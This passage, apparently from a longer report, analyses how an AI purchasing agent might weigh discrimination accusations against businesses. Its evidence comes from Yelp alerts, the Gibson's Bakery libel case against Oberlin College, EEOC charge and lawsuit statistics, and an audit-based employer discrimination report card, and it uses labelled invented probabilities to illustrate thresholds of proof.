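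The higher alert's effect on a business's sales is also unknown. Search Engine Land thought it could ruin a business in some communities. Snopes debunked a later fake headline about the alert increasing sales, and pointed out that three labelled businesses in 2022 were too few to support any conclusion about sales.

### One label for the accused and the victim

Yelp puts the same Public Attention Alert on a Black-owned café that racists have attacked online as on a café accused of refusing to serve Black customers. The difference hardly matters for Yelp's original purpose, because both cafés receive a flood of reviews from people who have never eaten there, and both pages need protecting until those reviews stop.

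An agent that avoids every business with an alert could punish more victims of racism than wrongdoers. Suppose 40% of the alerts are about victims, and half of the accusations against the other 60% are true. Then only 30% of the businesses with an alert did something wrong. Yelp doesn't publish the real split. Avoiding a victim would also be unusually harmful, since the café would lose customers because racists had attacked it, which may be what the attackers wanted. The agent has to find out what an alert is about before it acts on it or warns the user.

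### What a news report adds

The main objection to the higher alert is that a newspaper may only be repeating the accusation. Simple Justice's *Yelp Weaponized and Canceled* (2020) makes this argument with a story about two donated kayaks. The blogger asked a delivery driver, who was Black, to take his van round to the back of the house. They argued, and the driver threw one kayak on the ground and left with the other. The driver's employer then told the kayak maker that the blogger had used a racial slur. The blogger denied it, and the kayak maker had no way of knowing whom to believe. A reporter who phoned all of them might not have known either, but could still have accurately reported that the accusation was made. The blogger adds that once a viral accusation reaches the news, people treat it as doubly confirmed.

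Business owners had similar worries. Desarae Mueller-Fichepain, who runs a French restaurant in Omaha, told Claims Journal that it would be great to flag a racist restaurant, but that she didn't know "if Yelp should be the judge and jury".

Yelp answered that the higher alert was extremely rare, that it required articles from credible outlets and that businesses could avoid it by taking corrective action. Only the requirement for credible outlets has much to do with whether an accusation is true. But Yelp didn't name the outlets it considered credible, according to The Washington Times (2020), or define "resounding evidence", according to RetailWire's *Should Yelp be calling out businesses accused of racist behavior?* (2020). Because Yelp takes no side in factual disputes, it can't easily judge whether evidence is resounding, and in practice it leaves much of that judgement to journalists.

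How far an agent can do the same depends on how selective the journalists are. Suppose that, based on one accusation, there is a 40% probability that a firm discriminated. If the local paper prints nine in ten of the true accusations it hears about and six in ten of the false ones, a story raises the probability only to 50%. A stricter paper might want a video or a second witness, and print half of the true accusations but only one in twenty of the false ones. A story in that paper raises the probability to about 87%, enough for the agent to refuse to buy if its threshold is 80%. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

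Strict papers also leave out more real discrimination. In a *San Francisco Chronicle* column summarised by The Counter, the restaurant critic Soleil Ho called Yelp's policy "toothless" because racism often consists of small signals that make people feel unwelcome, and these rarely make the news. In the example, if the strict paper hears the accusation and prints nothing, the probability falls from 40% to about 26%, but if the paper never heard about it, its silence is not evidence.

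An agent can at least read the article and check what evidence the reporter had. Schlossberg's rant was on video, so readers didn't have to rely on anyone's account of it. If the article describes a recording, documents or witnesses who don't know each other, it adds evidence to the accusation. If it only quotes a viral post, the agent still has just one accusation, and should tell the user only that a customer has made it and whether the owner has denied it.

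## The cost of a false accusation: Gibson's Bakery and Oberlin College

In November 2016, Oberlin College, a private college in Ohio, suspended its orders from Gibson's Bakery, a family shop near the campus, because of an accusation of discrimination. A jury later decided that the college had libelled the bakery by helping to spread the accusation, and the college paid $36.59 million. The lawsuit also made public much of what the college's administrators had read when they suspended the orders, so we can ask how an AI agent would have judged the same evidence.

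### From a shoplifting incident to a suspended order

On the afternoon of 9 November, Allyn D. Gibson, an employee, suspected a Black student of stealing wine while trying to buy more with a fake ID. He chased the student out of the shop and held him in a nearby square until the police came. Two other Black students joined the struggle, and the police arrested all three. The state appeals court's opinion, *Gibson Bros., Inc. v. Oberlin College* (Carr, 2022), gives few details of the fight because the trial judge let neither side reargue it. Witnesses disagreed about who started the fight. According to The Oberlin Review's *Oberlin College v. Gibsons Bros., Inc*, Gibson told the police that the student had slapped a phone into his face, while a bystander said Gibson had grabbed a student who was just standing there.

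Between 200 and 300 people protested outside the bakery over the next two days. Their flyer, headed "DON'T BUY", called the bakery a "RACIST establishment with a LONG ACCOUNT of RACIAL PROFILING and DISCRIMINATION" and accused the owner of assaulting a student. The dean of students, Meredith Raimondo, handed a copy to a local reporter. On the first evening, the student senate passed a resolution accusing the bakery of "a history of racial profiling" and emailed it to every student. On 12 November, the head of the Africana studies department wrote on Facebook that the bakery profiled Black students.

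On 14 November, Raimondo had the college's caterer, Bon Appetit, stop buying from the bakery. The college suspended all business with the bakery until 30 January 2017, according to the trial judge's *Entry and Ruling on Defendants Oberlin College and Meredith Raimondo's Motions* (Miraldi, 2019). The suspension lasted eleven weeks, though the dining halls were shut for part of that time.

It is unclear how far the college acted because it believed the accusation. Raimondo testified that she wanted to appease angry students. The college's chief of staff testified that administrators feared students would throw the bakery's food on the floor and stamp on it. His testimony appears in KWGD's *Gibson Bros., Inc., et al. v. Oberlin College, et al* (2019), a partisan document by the bakery's lawyers that reproduces many trial exhibits. In one exhibit, written the day the orders stopped, an administrator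 calls spending at the bakery through a campus payment scheme "another tool for leverage".

The amount of evidence a caterer needs depends on which of these motives it has. It can stop serving food that nobody will eat without first deciding whether the baker is racist. Withholding orders to pressure the bakery is what Radzik calls coercion, and for that the caterer needs good evidence that the bakery was doing something wrong and could stop.

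### What the college knew, and when

The table combines dates from the two court opinions with emails from the trial exhibits. Its last column assumes the agent refuses to buy only when wrongdoing is highly probable.

| Date | What the college had | What it could have checked | What a purchasing agent could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Nov 2016 | Flyer, resolution, police report, students' accounts | Who owned the bakery, and which earlier incidents the authors meant | There is a serious accusation about one incident, and a claim of a history with no examples |
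| 11 Nov | A staff member's warning that the students had the wrong target, and a colleague's reply that many people had confirmed a pattern | First-hand accounts from people on both sides | The evidence conflicts, so tell the buyer and ask |
| 14 Nov: orders stop | A Facebook post repeating the accusation | Police records of arrests at the bakery | Little has changed, so don't refuse yet |
| 20 Dec | An alumnus's email saying that published police figures seemed to disprove the claim of bias | The figures themselves | A long history is somewhat less likely, so resume the orders |
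| 30 Jan 2017: orders resume | Signs that the students' allegations might be false | The same sources as before | The orders should already have resumed |
| 11 Aug 2017 | The students' guilty pleas and statements | The terms of the plea deal | Racial profiling in this incident is less likely |

On 14 November, an agent could easily have made the mistake of treating the flyer, the resolution and the Facebook post as three independent accusations. With the same invented figures as before, it would have put the probability at 96% and cancelled the order. But all three came from the same campus within three days, in response to the same incident, and none described an earlier one. If the agent counts them as a single accusation, the probability is 40%, which is enough for a warning but not a refusal.

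The staff member who wrote on 11 November had grown up in the town and had spoken to 15 friends there, all people of colour, who didn't think the Gibsons were racist. Reed, the administrator who later wrote about leverage, replied that this "doesn't change a damned thing for me". The colleague who mentioned a pattern said that high-school students at the protest were among those confirming it. Their accounts might have been important independent evidence if somebody had written them down and asked what each person had seen.

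In a statement to students on 11 November, the college's president and Raimondo said they would "commit every resource" to finding out what had happened and whether it was part of a pattern. When a reporter asked about the investigation in December, Raimondo suggested to colleagues that the college might reply that there wasn't one.

Even a quick check would have caught one mistake in the flyer. It blamed "the owner" for the assault, but Allyn D. Gibson did not own any part of the bakery. The owners were his father, David, and his grandfather, also named Allyn.

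The arrest records are some evidence against a long history of profiling, but they are less decisive than the alumnus thought, and an agent shouldn't treat them as disproof. KSL reports that, in police figures cited in the lawsuit, six of the 40 adults arrested for shoplifting at the bakery over five years were Black, or 15%. With so few arrests, the underlying share could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. It should be compared with the share of the bakery's customers who were Black, which nobody seems to have measured. Arrests also leave out customers whom staff followed around the shop but never accused.

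All three students pleaded guilty to attempted theft and aggravated trespass, and read out a statement that the bakery's employees "were not racially motivated". But Allen and Rockwell report in *Gibson's Trial Ends After 10-Month Legal Battle* that the statement was a condition of the plea deal, and that the student accused of stealing wine had faced two to eleven years in prison for robbery. He still denied the theft. A judge had rejected an earlier deal partly because he suspected the bakery had agreed to it for fear of "a permanent economic sanction". Both sides were under pressure, so neither's agreement is strong evidence of what happened.

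### From the verdict to the payment

The Gibsons sued on 7 November 2017, and the college suspended its business with them again. In June 2019, a jury awarded them $11,074,500 in compensation and $33,223,500 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Miraldi cut the total to about $25 million under Ohio's legal limits, then added $6,271,395 for the Gibsons' legal fees. The appeals court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2022. On 30 August, the Ohio Supreme Court voted four to three not to hear the case, according to *Gibson Bros, Inc. v. Oberlin College* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2020, later updated). The college began paying on 8 September, when the total with interest was $36.59 million.

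The suspended orders led to liability only because of how the college bought its food. Bon Appetit bought the bakery's goods in its own name, so the court treated it as a separate business that Raimondo had induced to stop doing business with the bakery. The jury held her liable for interference, but not the college. As Carr explains, a party to a business relationship can't commit interference by ending it, and neither can its agent. If the college had bought its own bread, cancelling the order would not have been interference. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agent declines to buy for its own user is probably safer than one whose agent persuades other buyers to leave.

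### How much the bakery lost

An accountant testified for the Gibsons about lost bakery profits, lost rent from apartments the family owned, and new rental buildings it could no longer afford. He projected the losses over 30 years because he expected the bakery, which dated from 1885, to last and thought a reputation for racism would take at least a generation to fade. A marketing professor added that bad word of mouth affects revenue twice as much as good. The college called the projection speculative, but the appeals court disagreed. More than a year after the protests, David Gibson told KSL that he had not taken a paycheck since they began.

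The projection still deserves some caution, because the accountant was the Gibsons' own witness and was forecasting three decades from less than three years of evidence. He accepted that many things had affected the business, including the protests, but blamed the college for the losses. The appeals court considered only whether the jury could reasonably believe him, and its opinion includes no sales figures.

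The award also doesn't show how much the suspended orders cost the bakery. The college's accounts show that it spent $3,695 there in the 2016 financial year, while individuals spent $54,058 through the campus payment scheme. These figures seem to leave out Bon Appetit's orders. Even so, an eleven-week suspension can hardly explain most of an $11 million award, which also covered emotional distress. The damage to the bakery's reputation probably cost it far more than the suspension. An agent that tells thousands of users that a shop is racist may therefore do more harm than one that quietly buys elsewhere.

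David Gibson had asked for something much cheaper, a message retracting the accusation. Legal Insurrection's *Gibson's Bakery v. Oberlin College*, a courtroom report on a blog sympathetic to the bakery, says he testified that this would have satisfied him. The college refused to correct the claims because it didn't want to anger its students further. It had resumed its orders in January, but that didn't repair the bakery's reputation.

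The compensation the jury awarded reflects the harm better than the final payment, which included punitive damages, legal fees and interest. Even half that compensation would be an enormous loss for a small bakery. Harm on that scale is a reason to set a high standard of proof. But one case can't show how often accusations are false. Estimating that requires records of many complaints, such as those kept by the US employment regulator.

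### When "racist" is an opinion

Defamation law punishes false statements of fact but protects opinions. To tell the two apart, Ohio courts consider the words used, whether anyone could verify them, the surrounding text, and the kind of publication they appear in.

Miraldi held that protesters who chanted "Gibson's is racist" were expressing an opinion. The flyer did more than that, because the phrase "long account" suggested knowledge of a record of past incidents. So did the word "history" in the student senate's resolution, which the senate said followed a review of the evidence. Anyone could in principle check whether such incidents had happened. Miraldi cited the college's promise to look for a pattern as a sign that there was something to check.

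The Facebook post was harder to classify because it said the bakery had been "bad for decades" and that its owners "profile Black students", which sounds like a factual claim. Miraldi treated it as an opinion because it was vague and exaggerated (it also called the food rotten), and because readers generally expect opinions on Facebook.

An agent summarizing the post could lose these distinctions. If it told a user that "the bakery has profiled Black students for decades", it would turn what the court considered an opinion into something much more like a statement of fact. Its answer would lack the angry tone and the Facebook setting that helped readers recognize the original as opinion. The agent would do better to say that a professor made the accusation during a protest and gave no examples. Attribution may not remove every legal risk, though, because Ohio law holds people responsible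 for helping to distribute a libel even if they didn't write it.

Because the Gibsons were private figures, they had to show only that the college was negligent, which in a libel case means failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether a statement is true. Miraldi said of the investigation the college had promised that "perhaps this is something they should have done prior to publishing". MacDonald and Barry ask much the same of boycotters, though the legal duty to check before publishing doesn't extend to decisions about where to shop.

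### The objections to the verdict

The college argued that the courts had held it responsible for its students' opinions, and that it couldn't be liable for failing to censor them. Oberlin College's *Gibson’s Bakery Litigation Updates* (2022) lists the groups that supported the college's appeal. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that won the Claiborne Hardware case, argued that the students had expressed opinions while calling for a boycott, a form of protest the law has historically protected. News organisations, libraries and booksellers feared they could face huge judgments for distributing other people's views on public questions.

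Carr answered that the case was about the college's conduct, not the students' right to protest. This argument is more convincing for the flyer than for the resolution. Witnesses said they saw Raimondo and another employee with stacks of flyers, though the college disputed much of this. For the resolution, the court relied largely on the college's support for the student senate, including funding, access to mass email and a display case where the resolution stayed for almost a year. Miller Canfield's *Ohio Court of Appeals Affirms $30 Million Libel Verdict Against Oberlin College* (2022), a law firm's note, warned that this reasoning could make institutions liable for much more of what their students and employees say.

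The college also complained that the jury heard only one side of the evidence about racism. Several Black residents testified that they had never seen any at the bakery, while Miraldi stopped administrators from repeating what they had heard from others. Carr replied that the administrators' testimony would have been hearsay, and that the college had called no one who said they had experienced discrimination there. The jury also never saw Facebook posts about Black people that Allyn D. Gibson had written between 2012 and 2017, which stayed sealed until 2021. Those posts are evidence of his motives for chasing a student that afternoon, but much weaker evidence that the owners had a history of profiling. An agent reading the whole record today should think the "long account" of profiling improbable, and be less sure about Gibson's motives.

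## Complaints, findings and lawsuits: the US employment regulator

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces American laws against discrimination at work. Workers generally have to complain to it before they can sue. The EEOC closes most complaints without deciding whether discrimination occurred, so its files don't show how often accusations are true. But an AI agent will often come across phrases like "reasonable cause found" or "settled with the EEOC", and some of these phrases reflect much more evidence than others.

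The EEOC deals only with how employers treat workers and job applicants. A hotel that turns away Black guests won't appear in its files unless the hotel also mistreats its staff. The main federal law on workplace discrimination also exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees, so a small shop can have a clean federal record even if it discriminates against its workers.

### From complaint to courtroom

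A warehouse worker who believes her manager refused her a promotion because she is Black can file a charge, which is a formal complaint, with the EEOC. The EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*, written for employers, says that the agency notifies the employer within 10 days and that a charge is not a finding.

The EEOC sorts charges by how strong they look. It closes the weakest quickly, often as soon as they arrive, including those about conduct that the laws it enforces don't cover. For many of the others it offers mediation, which either side can refuse. According to a lawyer's note on JD Supra, a settlement at this stage tends to cost far less than one after a lawsuit. It also saves the employer the expense of a defence, so an employer that did nothing wrong may still prefer to settle.

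If the two sides don't settle, the EEOC usually asks the employer for a position statement, which gives its account with supporting documents. The EEOC lets the worker read the statement and asks her to reply within 30 days. Investigators can demand personnel files, visit the warehouse and interview her co-workers without the employer's permission. In 2023, the average charge took about 11 months to resolve.

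The EEOC then decides whether there is reasonable cause, which its *Definitions of Terms* (2020) defines as the agency's belief, based on the evidence it gathered, that discrimination occurred. If it can't reach that conclusion, it dismisses the charge. The dismissal notice used to tell both sides that the EEOC had been unable to establish a violation. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the revised notice says that the EEOC makes no determination about what further investigation would show, and adds that "This does not mean the claims have no merit."

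After finding reasonable cause, the EEOC must attempt conciliation, a confidential negotiation with the employer. The median conciliation lasts 54 days, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2025). If conciliation fails, the EEOC can sue, but it does so in only a small number of cases, according to Parker Poe's *EEOC Litigation Report Demonstrates Agency's Priorities* (2024). If it doesn't sue, it sends a right-to-sue letter to the worker, who then has 90 days to file her own lawsuit.

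Workers get 90 days to sue even when the EEOC dismisses their charges, and they can request a right-to-sue letter before the investigation ends. An agent that reads "the EEOC gave her the right to sue" therefore can't tell from that statement whether the EEOC believed her.

In court, the employer can ask a judge to throw the case out before anyone hears evidence. If the judge refuses, newspapers may report that the case "can proceed", but this means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it happened. In 2025, for example, an appeals court revived the EEOC's sexual harassment claims against the railway BNSF without deciding whether the harassment had happened. Later the employer can ask for summary judgment, arguing that no reasonable jury could find against it on the evidence both sides have gathered. Normally, only a trial settles which side's account is more likely.

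| Event | Who has decided | Standard | Has the employer been heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge filed | Nobody | None | No |
| Mediated settlement | The two sides | Both prefer it to continuing | Yes, but nobody ruled on its defence |
| Charge dismissed | EEOC | It could not conclude that discrimination occurred | Usually |
| Reasonable cause | EEOC | It believes discrimination occurred | Yes, but not at a trial |
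| Right-to-sue letter | Nobody | None | Not necessarily |
| Lawsuit filed | The worker or the EEOC | Their own judgement | Not yet by the court |
| Judge lets the case proceed | Judge | The allegations, if true, would be unlawful | On the law only |
| Summary judgment refused | Judge | A reasonable jury could find discrimination | Yes, on the written evidence |
| Court-approved settlement | Both sides, then a judge | The terms are fair and adequate | Yes, but nobody ruled on the facts |
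| Verdict | Judge or jury | More likely than not | Yes, fully |

### How many complaints reach each stage

In the financial year that ended in September 2025, the EEOC received 88,201 charges and closed 90,743, according to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026). About 17.5% of the closed charges, or nearly 15,900, were what the agency calls merit resolutions, which include both findings of reasonable cause and settlements in which nobody assessed the merits.

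In 2020, the EEOC dismissed 66.8% of charges for lack of reasonable cause and closed 15.8% for administrative reasons, such as a missed deadline or a worker withdrawing. The other 17.4% were merit resolutions (EEOC, 2021). These figures are probably still a fair guide, because the share of merit resolutions has hardly changed since then.

Findings of reasonable cause are much rarer than merit resolutions. In 2025, mediation settled 7,929 charges for an average of about $31,000 each. If all of these counted as merit resolutions, at most 9% of closed charges ended in a finding of reasonable cause. The true share is probably nearer 3%, as it was in the late 2010s. Conciliation succeeded in 34.5% of the EEOC's attempts.

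The EEOC filed 94 lawsuits that year, roughly one for every 940 charges it received. The *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* gives a success rate of 96.5% for the suits the agency concluded, but 103 of the 109 successes were settlements. Courts decided ten cases. The EEOC won six of them, two by default because the employer failed to defend itself, so it won four of the eight contested cases.

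Workers who bring their own lawsuits do worse. The law professors Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab found that plaintiffs won 15% of the federal job discrimination cases that courts decided between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51% of other civil cases. Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster studied a sample of federal job discrimination suits filed between 1988 and 2003 and found that more than half settled. Only about 6% went to trial, and plaintiffs won roughly a third of those, or about 2% of all the suits.

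The 85% and 98% figures don't measure what share of the accusations were false. Employers have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves judges with weaker ones. A plaintiff also loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Why these are not rates of truth

Proving motive is hard even when the accusation is true. The trucking company Werner made it unusually easy by telling a deaf applicant, Victor Robinson, that it couldn't hire him "because of your deafness". Most employers who reject someone for an unlawful reason presumably give a lawful one or none at all. Someone who has lost a job can often compare their treatment with a colleague's, but a rejected applicant rarely knows who was hired instead. This may partly explain why 64 of the EEOC's 94 suits in 2025 involved dismissals and only 16 involved hiring. Researchers who send employers matched fictitious applications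 can detect some of the hiring discrimination that individual applicants can't see.

Many victims also never complain. An EEOC task force reported in 2016 that roughly three in four people who experienced harassment at work never even raised it with a supervisor, manager or union representative. The number who do complain changes for reasons that may have little to do with employers' conduct. *Annual Report on EEOC Developments* (Borgel, Brailey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from a law firm that represents employers, counts 61,331 charges in 2021 and 88,531 in 2024, a 44% rise, and discrimination is very unlikely to have grown that much in three years.

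An example with invented numbers shows how little we can learn from the published totals. Suppose 30% of charges are true. The EEOC finds reasonable cause in 9% of the true charges and 0.5% of the false ones, and dismisses 60% of the true charges and 70% of the false ones. It therefore finds cause in about 3% of all charges and dismisses 67%, close to the agency's actual rates. A finding of cause raises the probability of discrimination from 30% to 89%, while a dismissal lowers it only to 27%.

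But the totals would look almost the same if the EEOC found cause in 6.5% of the true charges and 1.5% of the false ones. A charge with a finding of cause would then have a 65% probability of being true, which is too low for an agent that needs 80% before it refuses to buy. The EEOC's statistics don't show which version is closer to the truth. A dismissal is weak evidence in both, so an agent shouldn't tell its user that the EEOC "cleared" an employer.

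### Large employers and small ones

Large employers attract more complaints simply because they employ more people. Compare two invented companies over one year:

| | Employees | Charges | Charges per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supermarket chain | 300,000 | 150 | 5 |
| Regional furniture maker | 1,500 | 3 | 20 |

An agent that counts charges will rate the supermarket fifty times worse than the furniture maker, even though the furniture maker has four times as many charges per employee. The supermarket is slightly below the national average of about six charges per 10,000 workers (88,201 charges across roughly 160 million jobs).

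The furniture maker's rate is much less certain. If its true rate were the same as the supermarket's, it would average 0.75 charges a year, but would still get three or more in about one year out of 25. The country has thousands of companies of that size, so many will look bad each year by chance alone. Fifteen charges over five years would be very hard to explain by chance, unless most of them came from one dispute with one manager.

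An agent can rarely make this comparison with charges, because federal law forbids the EEOC to publish them, but it can use lawsuits, which are public. If one charge in 20 leads to a lawsuit, the supermarket will be sued seven or eight times a year, while a company of the furniture maker's size with an average record will be sued about once every 25 years. Practically every very large employer has been sued for discrimination, so knowing that a supermarket chain has been sued does almost nothing to distinguish it from other chains.

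Even the rate of complaints per employee is only a rough guide. Workers at companies with high staff turnover have more dismissals to complain about, and workers who know their rights are more likely to file a complaint. The best comparison is with other companies in the same trade.

### What an agent can infer

If a company has been sued for discrimination, the agent should read the complaint. It may cite emails or name witnesses, or it may contain little beyond the worker's suspicion. Unless the agent finds emails, witnesses or similar evidence, it has only one accusation and can at most warn the user. A suit by the EEOC deserves more weight than a private one because the agency has normally investigated, found reasonable cause and tried to settle before it sues.

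"Reasonable cause found" is an official finding, made after the employer had a chance to reply. It is the agency's belief rather than a court's judgment, and the agency may later argue the case against the employer. If the worker sues, the finding is admissible as evidence, according to FindLaw's *Handling EEOC Discrimination Charges*, but it doesn't decide the case. A finding seems enough reason for an agent to tell the user about it and ask before buying. Before refusing on its own judgment, the agent should know what the investigators found. It can seldom find this out unless the case reaches court or the EEOC announces a settlement.

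The strength of the evidence varies most among settled cases. The EEOC normally settles lawsuits through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. Employers commonly sign without admitting anything, and the judge approves the terms without deciding what happened. But the EEOC requires these settlements to be public, so an agent can at least read what the employer was accused of.

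The EEOC sued a Florida branch of the car rental company Enterprise, alleging that managers avoided hiring trainees aged 40 or over. That age group submitted about 15% of the applications but made up less than 3% of hires, and the EEOC had identified more than 125 witnesses to questions or remarks about age. The company settled for $1.8 million in September 2025. No court found it liable, yet the evidence looks stronger than in many cases that end in a verdict. An agent can learn very little from a confidential $31,000 settlement reached after a morning's mediation. In both cases the agent should say that the employer paid to settle an accusation, since "paid a fine for discrimination" would be false.

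A decree may also require the employer to adopt new hiring rules, provide training and accept an outside monitor for several years. A user who wants to avoid complicity in current discrimination might reasonably worry less about a company halfway through a decree than about a similar company that nobody has investigated.

"Found liable" is the strongest of the four, but a civil verdict requires a probability only just above 50%. An agent that needs 80% can't treat every verdict as sufficient, though many rest on much stronger evidence than that minimum. For example, Werner's own explanation to Robinson leaves little doubt about why it rejected him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The agent should also check whether the jury blamed one supervisor or a company policy, because one supervisor's conduct is a poor reason to avoid an employer of 300,000 people.

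The size of an award is a bad measure of how serious the wrong was. The jury in Robinson's case awarded $36 million in punitive damages, which the judge had to cut to the legal limit. In a sexual harassment case against SkyWest Airlines, the limit reduced an award of more than $2 million to $300,000. An agent that ranks employers by headline amounts will be comparing some employers' jury awards with others' final payments.

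### When the agency changes its priorities

The EEOC's choice of employers to sue depends partly on who runs it. In January 2025, President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, HR Dive reports, and the agency lost the quorum it needed to approve some kinds of lawsuit. Its staff fell from 2,170 to 1,809 over the financial year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, prioritised religious bias, preferences for foreign workers, women's single-sex spaces and corporate diversity programmes, which are themselves disputed. Since January 2026, the commissioners have had to vote on nearly every new lawsuit.

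Over 34% of charges in 2024 involved race, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), or roughly 30,000 charges. The EEOC filed about 15 lawsuits involving race that year and two in 2025. Over the same period, the share of its suits involving religion rose from 2.7% to 10.6%. Workplaces can't have changed that much in a year, so an agent that judged by EEOC lawsuits alone would wrongly conclude that racial discrimination had almost vanished.

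Even before the change, the agency filed only about one race suit for every 2,000 race charges, so the lack of a suit was never much evidence that a company was innocent. The agent should still judge any suit or finding on its evidence, whatever the agency's reasons for pursuing it. It should also check that the user cares about the kind of discrimination alleged. In 2025, the EEOC found reasonable cause against the healthcare provider Mercyhealth for refusing religious exemptions from its COVID-19 vaccine requirement, and the company paid over $1 million to settle. A user who says "Don't buy from companies that discriminate" may or may not mean cases like this, so the agent should ask.

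In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a neutral rule has unequal results. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue over disparate impact themselves, but an agent that waits for an EEOC finding before avoiding a business will now miss nearly every such case.

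## Statistical evidence on named employers: the discrimination report card

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers matched fictitious applications under different names and see which ones get a reply. They usually send each employer only a few applications, so the results show how common discrimination is but not which employers discriminate. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) grades 97 large American employers by name, using an earlier experiment in which each company received enough applications to be graded individually. An AI agent that looks up one of these employers can find a rating that doesn't depend on anybody's complaint.

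### Eighty-four thousand applications

The researchers started with the 2018 Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and chose 108 that advertised enough entry-level jobs around the country. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they aimed to apply for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county to avoid testing the same manager repeatedly. They tried to send four pairs of applications to each job. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha or Jamal, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily or Greg. They sent about 84,000 applications to 11,000 jobs and recorded whether the company tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

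A computer assigned the names, schooling and work histories at random, so weaker CVs can't explain a consistent gap between Black and white applicants. Employers might have reacted to the social class that a name suggests, but then they would probably have treated some Black names better than others, and Kline and colleagues found no significant differences among names of the same race and sex. Even if an employer cared only about family background, Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, expect courts to treat any use of such names in hiring as a pretext for discrimination.

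Eleven companies contacted too few applicants, or had too few jobs in the sample, to give reliable results. The other 97 contacted 25.6% of white applicants and 23.6% of Black applicants on average, so Black applicants got about 8% fewer contacts. The 2024 paper also describes the typical company as favouring white names by roughly 10%. That figure is the average of each company's own percentage gap, so companies with low contact rates count as much as those with high ones. An earlier version, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), gives 7% fewer contacts, a figure from the team's first analysis of the experiment. The differences between these estimates are too small to affect what an agent should do.

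The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A customer who knew which companies these were could avoid a lot of discrimination by avoiding a few employers, but identifying them is hard.

### From contact rates to grades

AutoNation, a chain of car dealers, contacted 14% of its white applicants and 9% of its Black ones, the largest proportional gap among the 97 employers. But it received only 869 applications and responded to few of them, so chance may have exaggerated the gap.

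Kline and colleagues measure each gap as a difference in logarithms, so 0.10 means roughly 10%. AutoNation's measured gap is 0.43, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.13. Across the companies, the average standard error of 0.104 is larger than the average gap of 0.095. Twenty-one companies appear to favour Black names, but chance could plausibly account for all 21 results.

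The researchers therefore start by shrinking each measured gap towards the average for a group of companies. In its simplest form the calculation is

estimate = *w* × measured gap + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *s*²).

*V* is the variance of the true gaps between companies, and *s* is the standard error of this company's result. Suppose the measured gap is 40%, the group average is 10%, and true gaps have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, which is about what the experiment found. If the standard error is also 7 points, *w* is one half and the estimate is 25%. If the standard error is 14 points, *w* is one fifth and the estimate is 16%.

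Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the results for all the other companies. This is an advantage over judging an accusation, where the agent has to guess the prior.

The report card's calculation is more elaborate than this formula. Companies with noisier results tended to have larger gaps, so the researchers shrink each result towards those of companies with similar standard errors. They also assume that no company favours Black names. AutoNation's gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.23. Genuine Parts, which owns the Napa car parts business, had a smaller measured gap of 0.33, but its standard error was only 0.07, so its estimate shrinks only to 0.25. As a result, it ranks worse than AutoNation.

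The next step is to compare companies two at a time. For each of the 4,656 possible pairs, the researchers calculate the posterior probability *π* that one company is more biased than the other. They can rank the pair or call it a tie. A correct ranking earns *λ* points, a wrong one loses one point, and a tie scores nothing, so ranking the pair is worthwhile when

*λπ* > 1 − *π*, which means *π* > 1/(1 + *λ*).

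This is the general formula for the standard of proof, where 1 is the harm of a false sanction and *λ* is the harm of a missed one. The researchers set *λ* at 0.25, which makes a wrong ranking four times as bad as a correct one is good and puts the threshold at 80%.

Applying the rule to each pair separately can produce contradictions. Suppose there is a 92% probability that company A is more biased than company C. Company B lies midway between them, so there is only a 76% probability that A is more biased than B, and the same probability that B is more biased than C. The rule ties B with both A and C but ranks A as worse than C, and no set of grades can satisfy all three results. The researchers therefore use a computer to search for the grades with the best total score over all pairs. In this example, B would get the same grade as either A or C and a different grade from the other, although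 that ranking would have only a 76% probability of being correct.

The report card gives each company one of three grades. Genuine Parts and AutoNation get the worst, with an average estimated gap of 24%. Fourteen companies, including Kroger and Target, get the best, with an average estimated gap of 3%. The remaining 81 are in the middle.

The 80% is the confidence required to conclude that one company discriminates more than another, but an agent deciding on a sanction needs to know whether a company discriminates at all. The report card can't show that, because its model assumes that every company favours white names at least slightly. State Farm, an insurer, contacted 5% of its white applicants and 8% of its Black ones. This result was so noisy that the model gives it little weight and estimates that State Farm favours white applicants by about 16%. That estimate could be reasonable, but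 an agent would be wrong to tell its user that the experiment found State Farm favouring white applicants.

A second justification for the threshold depends on who reads the grades. Some readers may already know which of two companies is worse. A wrong grade misleads these readers, but they choose correctly if the companies are tied, so the threshold should rise with the number of such readers. A threshold of 80% is right if they make up 60% of the audience. Hardly anyone who uses a shopping agent knows how Genuine Parts hires, so this argument would lower the threshold for shopping agent users to nearly 50%. But the argument covers only whether readers choose the less biased company and leaves out the harm a wrong grade does to the company, so it can't be used to decide when an agent should impose a sanction.

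### How often the grades are wrong

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a summary from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports that less than 4% of comparisons between companies are misleading. The exact figure is 3.9% of all 4,656 pairs, but that total includes 3,332 pairs in which both companies have the same grade and so can't be in the wrong order. Of the 1,324 pairs that the grades do rank, about 180, or roughly one in seven, are probably in the wrong order. Comparisons between the worst grade and the best are much safer, with fewer than one in a hundred wrong.

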